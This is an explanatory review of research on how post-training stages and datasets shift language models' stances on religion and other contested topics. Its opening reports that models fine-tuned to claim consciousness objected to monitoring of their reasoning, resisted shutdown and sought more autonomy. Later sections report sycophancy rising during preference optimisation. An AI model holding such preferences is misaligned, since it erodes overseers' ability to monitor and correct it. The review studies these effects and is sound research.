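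A better way to test the link is to train a model to claim consciousness and then see what else changes. Chua, Betley, Marks and Evans did the first half of this test in *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026), the source of the examples that both Kim and colleagues and Guan used. According to *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), the models fine-tuned on these claims developed preferences that the training text didn't mention. They objected to monitoring of their reasoning, expressed sadness about being shut down, and wanted lasting memory and more autonomy. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

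This shows that training a model to claim consciousness can change its other answers, which makes Kim and colleagues' idea more plausible. But those preferences all concern the model's own situation. A character who claims to be conscious would naturally dislike being shut down, but it could easily be an atheist.

Ishikawa and colleagues trained five small models, including Gemma 2 2B, to express feelings and self-awareness, and compared them with copies trained to do the opposite. The models that expressed feelings scored 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. They were slightly more likely to answer correctly in a test where users voiced opinions that were often wrong, so the training doesn't seem to have made them agree with everything. The lower TruthfulQA scores are a faint hint that self-attributed feelings and mistaken beliefs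 can increase together, but the effect is tiny and the test covers many kinds of misconception.

Nobody seems to have given such models a survey about God and the supernatural. One could fine-tune one copy of a model to claim that it is conscious and another to claim something equally false but unrelated to minds, such as that it owns a car, and then ask both about God, ghosts and crystal healing. If belief in God and ghosts rose only in the first copy, the case for Kim and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

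## Which training stage and which data move the answers

Researchers can trace a shift to its source by fine-tuning copies of one model on different text, as in that last proposal, or by surveying the checkpoints that some developers publish after each stage of post-training. They have used both methods mostly to study social and political opinions, but a few results concern religion.

### Dividing a shift among the stages

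Suppose a developer publishes a base model and checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. With $B$, $S$, $D$ and $P$ for their scores on an afterlife item, the whole shift is

$$P - B = (S - B) + (D - S) + (P - D)$$

If a model scores 2.9 before post-training, 2.2 after fine-tuning, 1.9 after preference optimisation and still 1.9 after reinforcement learning (invented numbers), fine-tuning accounts for 0.7 of the 1.0-point drop and preference optimisation for the other 0.3.

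The first of these steps is the hardest to trust because the base model usually needs a different prompt format from the later checkpoints. Some of the 0.7 could come from the change in format, which would make fine-tuning look more important than it is.

Retraining avoids this problem. If a researcher fine-tunes two copies of one base model on different datasets, the difference between their shifts is $(S_1 - B) - (S_2 - B) = S_1 - S_2$, where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the copies' scores and $B$ is the base model's score. Because $B$ cancels out, the comparison doesn't depend on how well the base model answers surveys.

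### The same base model with two fine-tuning datasets

Bhatia and colleagues combined the two methods. They post-trained four base models themselves (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion) and questioned them at many points during training. GPT-4o labeled the replies to their 550 questions as supportive, opposed or neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro later gave the same label in 93% of 25,000 cases.

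Their *drift magnitude* is the change in a stance's average probability between two checkpoints. The *drift time* is the fraction of training that passes before that probability comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point.

The WildChat fine-tuning dataset contains real people's conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while the other dataset, Alpaca, contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model wrote. On immigration, the smaller Llama model's neutral replies rose by 0.38 after fine-tuning on WildChat, with a drift time of 0.09. With Alpaca, neutral replies rose by only 0.01, while supportive replies rose by 0.15.

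The models evidently reproduced the stances in their training data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues classified 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. So a model trained on responses from another company's chatbot can learn to avoid contested questions, even if its developers only wanted it to follow instructions.

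The WildChat run lasted about 6,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 500, so a drift time of 9% of training is roughly the first checkpoint. By then the model had seen about 64,000 conversations, more than the whole Alpaca training set, so the drift was slower than the percentage suggests. The difference in dataset size may explain part of the difference in drift magnitude, but it can't explain why one dataset produced neutrality and the other support.

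### Preference optimisation with similar and opposed replies

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models on two public collections of ranked replies, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used three methods: direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler variant called SimPO, and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning with a reward model. They conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no" drift. Their results for UltraFeedback are less uniform than that:

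| Topic | Change in support: PPO, DPO, SimPO | Change in neutral: PPO, DPO, SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05, +0.07, +0.11 | −0.05, −0.13, −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11, +0.02, +0.18 | −0.10, −0.12, −0.17 |
| Climate action | +0.20, +0.01, +0.27 | −0.18, −0.10, −0.24 |

A rise of 0.27 is larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca produced on immigration. Neutral replies became less common in all nine cases. Preference optimisation usually moved stances less than WildChat did, but its effect was not negligible.

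The researchers' explanation for the smaller changes is that the better and worse replies in these collections mostly take the same stance and differ in style. To test this, they had a language model write pairs of replies that disagreed, one for and one against each topic, and marked one side as better throughout. Religion was one of the topics. The table shows how far the favoured stance moved in models that had first been fine-tuned on WildChat:

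| Model and method | Support for religion marked as better: change in support | Opposition marked as better: change in opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, PPO | +0.01 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3 3B, DPO | +0.43 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3 3B, SimPO | +0.09 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B, PPO | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B, DPO | +0.49 | +0.17 |
| Qwen 3 4B, SimPO | +0.07 | −0.01 |

DPO can therefore change stances on religion a great deal, in either direction, if the ranked replies disagree about religion. PPO hardly changed them, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. But for the models first fine-tuned on Alpaca, the paper reports that PPO raised opposition to religion by 0.50. The drift magnitudes reported for Llama and Qwen in that setting are identical on every topic, so at least one set must be a mistake.

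It is also unclear what these models came to support, because the judge's label for the topic was only "religion and spirituality beliefs". A reply that defended people's freedom to worship might count as support without affirming that God exists. The paper reports that training on WildChat made models more neutral across topics, but it doesn't give separate figures for how fine-tuning affected religious stances.

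### Evangelical answers in different proportions

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* varied the data more finely. It started from the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and took questions from the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had used. For religion, it compared evangelical Protestants with everyone else and kept the 104 questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. Only about a dozen questions in the full set concern religion, so at least 90 or so of these 104 are about something else. The study is therefore better evidence about how a model picks up a religious group's general opinions than about belief in God.

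They reworded half of the questions 25 times each for training and held back the other half. They then made eleven versions of the training set, in which the share of evangelical answers, $p$, ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. If a trained model gives the evangelical answer to $n_1$ questions and the other group's answer to $n_2$, its *agreement score* is

$$A = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

A score of 0.5 means the model gives each group's answer equally often. The *amplification score* is $A - p$ when $p$ is above 0.5, and $p - A$ when it is below. Suppose 70% of the training answers are evangelical, and the model gives the evangelical answer to 44 of the 52 trained questions, the other group's answer to 6, and neither to 2. Its agreement score is 44/50 = 0.88 and its amplification score is 0.18, so it favours the evangelical answer more strongly than its training data did.

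The five training paths all began with supervised fine-tuning. Some added DPO, and some added GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that compares several replies to the same prompt. These are the amplification scores for religion in percentage points, averaged here over the three models:

| Training path | Trained questions | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | +15.8 | −3.3 |
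| Fine-tuning, then DPO | +16.8 | −4.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | +8.6 | −2.9 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, then GRPO | +6.3 | −5.5 |
| Fine-tuning, GRPO, then DPO | +15.8 | −6.2 |

Paths that end in GRPO amplify the lean least. The authors conclude that post-training in general exaggerates any imbalance in the data, but the scoring could produce much of this effect because they recorded only each model's most probable answer. A model that learned a 70–30 mixture perfectly would give the evangelical answer a probability of 0.70 on every trained question. Its most probable answer would always be the evangelical one, for an agreement score of 1.00. Averaged over the uneven mixtures, perfect learning would give an amplification score of 25 points, more than any of the models reached.

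Repeating the analysis with full probabilities showed less amplification, but still some. But the second score compares the model with the real groups, whose answers are often close together. If 55% of evangelicals and 45% of other people choose an answer, a model that gives it a 70% probability exceeds the evangelicals' rate and again scores 1.00. So "amplification" may often mean only that the model learned the mixture. Users would still notice the amplification at a low temperature.

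When the models wrote out some reasoning before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the mixture in the data. They still leaned towards whichever group had supplied more of the answers.

The held-back questions may matter most for religion. Their amplification scores are negative, but agreement still rose with the evangelical share of the training data, mainly between 30% and 70%. Training on evangelicals' answers to some questions made the models answer others more like evangelicals. Similarly, training on opinions about guns or family life might change how a model answers questions about God, although the study didn't test this.

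A lean that arises early can also be hard to remove. In tests with Democratic and Republican answers, a second round of fine-tuning on balanced data removed the lean, but DPO on balanced data left it almost unchanged. Strongly partisan models moved back to the center only when a clear majority of the training answers came from the opposing side.

The trained models also passed their leanings on to other models. The researchers collected the trained models' answers to 5,000 questions from ordinary benchmarks, such as school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. The smaller models moved towards their teacher's group in every combination, most strongly when the teacher had learned from the religion questions. A developer that trains on another model's output could therefore import a religious group's opinions without using any text about religion.

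The study doesn't show how far any of these models moved from its base version, because it has no scores for the base models. Each base model's most probable answer was the first option on at least 95% of the questions. This pattern also makes it a little more plausible that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B chose "strongly agree" on the PI-18 because that option came first.

### Targeted training and the importance of God

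Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested models on the World Values Survey question "How important is God in your life?", which is answered from 1 to 10. They told each model to answer as a person of a given country, sex, age group and level of education, which avoids the oddity of asking a model about its own life. They used 63 such profiles from the United States, China and Slovakia, and each model answered 100 times per profile.

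The post-trained models gave a narrow range of answers from the start. Gemma 3 12B answered 7 for almost everyone. Qwen3 4B answered 7 or 8 even for Chinese people, although 52% of the survey's Chinese respondents chose 1.

The researchers then fine-tuned two models, each on the five profiles it had portrayed worst. The training data were those groups' most common answers to non-religious questions, so any change in the models' answers to the God item had to carry over from other subjects.

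- Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, learned from five American profiles. Its average distance from those groups' real answers on God fell by 16.8%, from about 3.1 to 2.6 points on the ten-point scale.
- Qwen3 4B learned from five Chinese profiles. Its distance rose by 13.9%, from about 5.2 to 5.9 points, though this was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

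Czolgowski and Iyasele take the first result as a sign that Bielik had learned something general about American culture. But Bielik also began to overstate how important God is to Chinese people, and the gap between its answers and their real ones grew by 50%. Qwen's ratings for most of its Chinese profiles also rose, even though it had been trained on answers from a largely secular country. A general shift towards higher numbers would explain both results. Asking an unrelated question on the same 1-to-10 scale before and after training would have tested this.

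Training on other subjects can move a model's answer to a question about God by about half a point, but it isn't clear that this shift reflects a change in how the model portrays religion.

### Open checkpoints

The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI are the obvious candidates for measuring how answers about God change after each training stage, because the institute publishes a checkpoint after each one. For other behaviours in these models, findings differ on which stage has the largest effect.

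*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) looked at choices between risky options and found no systematic change from preference optimisation or reinforcement learning in Olmo 3. It suggests supervised fine-tuning as the likely source of the differences between versions. For other traits, the big change came at preference optimisation. Parikh found that a user's stated view raised Olmo 3.1 32B's agreement by 19 points before this stage and by 42 points after it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter version more than doubled at the same stage. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), an overall measure of bias rose from 35.8% after fine-tuning to 46.2% after preference optimisation and 51.5% after reinforcement learning.

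The content of the ranked pairs seems to explain some of this. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias towards harmless options in two versions of the 32-billion-parameter model. In the Instruct version, whose pairs rank chat replies, the bias barely changed during fine-tuning and rose sharply at preference optimisation. In the Think version, whose pairs rank good and bad reasoning, it stayed near the base model's level throughout. This fits what Bhatia and colleagues found when they made the paired replies disagree.

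One part of Olmo 3's preference data has 125,000 pairs in which the preferred reply comes from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a tiny Qwen model. Nobody had to judge whether either reply flattered the user, yet training on this part alone made the model more sycophantic than training on pairs that a GPT model had judged. Large and small models differ in many ways, which could easily include how they answer questions about God.

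The closest result on religion comes from *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), which tested how often OLMo 2 1B preferred the more stereotyped of two sentences. For religious stereotypes, the rate was 41% after fine-tuning, 43% after preference optimisation and 41% at the end of reinforcement learning. Judging by the exact scores, the test has about 111 religious sentence pairs, so the rise and fall amount to two pairs. A preference for stereotyped sentences is also a poor guide to whether a model affirms an afterlife.

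OLMo 2 13B's training data are open, so Ceron and colleagues were able to count the political documents used at each stage. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 2.8 to 1 in the main pretraining data, 12 to 1 in the fine-tuning data and 6 to 1 in the preference data, though the later stages contained much less political text overall. A similar count of religious and sceptical documents would show whether the fine-tuning data also favour one side on religion.

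### Candidate causes

*Imitated neutrality* has the best support. Fine-tuning on a single dataset of a cautious chatbot's replies made models more neutral, while training the same base model on other data did not. Imitation could easily explain why a post-trained model surveys several views of the afterlife instead of choosing one. It can't fully explain the drop in Llama 3.1 70B's PI-18 scores, because a model that picked only "slightly agree" or "slightly disagree" could not score below 2 on any scale, and the post-trained Llama scored below 1.97 on the Safe scale.

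*Harmlessness data* could account for that low score, as Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggested. The Olmo results show that post-training can create a preference for harmless options, but a model may prefer them without describing the world as dangerous. HH-RLHF, which includes comparisons of how harmful replies are, hardly changed stances on abortion. The two Olmo versions offer a good test, because if the explanation is right, preference optimisation should lower the Instruct version's score on Safe but not the Think version's.

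*Raters' views* can matter only if the replies they compare take different positions. In the two public collections they seldom did, though a company's own data may differ. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect that Qwen gave such high ratings for Chinese people because raters find moderately religious answers safer than dismissive ones. They didn't test the base version of Qwen3 4B, which is public, so the pattern may predate post-training. Their explanation also seems hard to reconcile with Guan's finding that six post-trained models gave religious beliefs very low credence when asked directly. Raters' preferences could explain either result, so testing the explanation would require data on how raters scored replies about God.

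*Written rules for assistants* have the least evidence behind them. Guan suggests that training to respect religious beliefs could lead a model to accept "it is a mystery" from a religious expert but treat it as a reason for doubt in science. This effect should be weaker in base models, but Guan notes that this has not yet been tested. Models give religious claims low credence when asked directly, which rules out a general reluctance to doubt religion. The company documents read by Wingate and colleagues hardly mention religion, although broader rules about contested topics may cover it.

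These causes can overlap. The models that learned neutrality from WildChat were trained without rules about contested topics, but they learned from the replies of a chatbot whose developer may well have had such rules.
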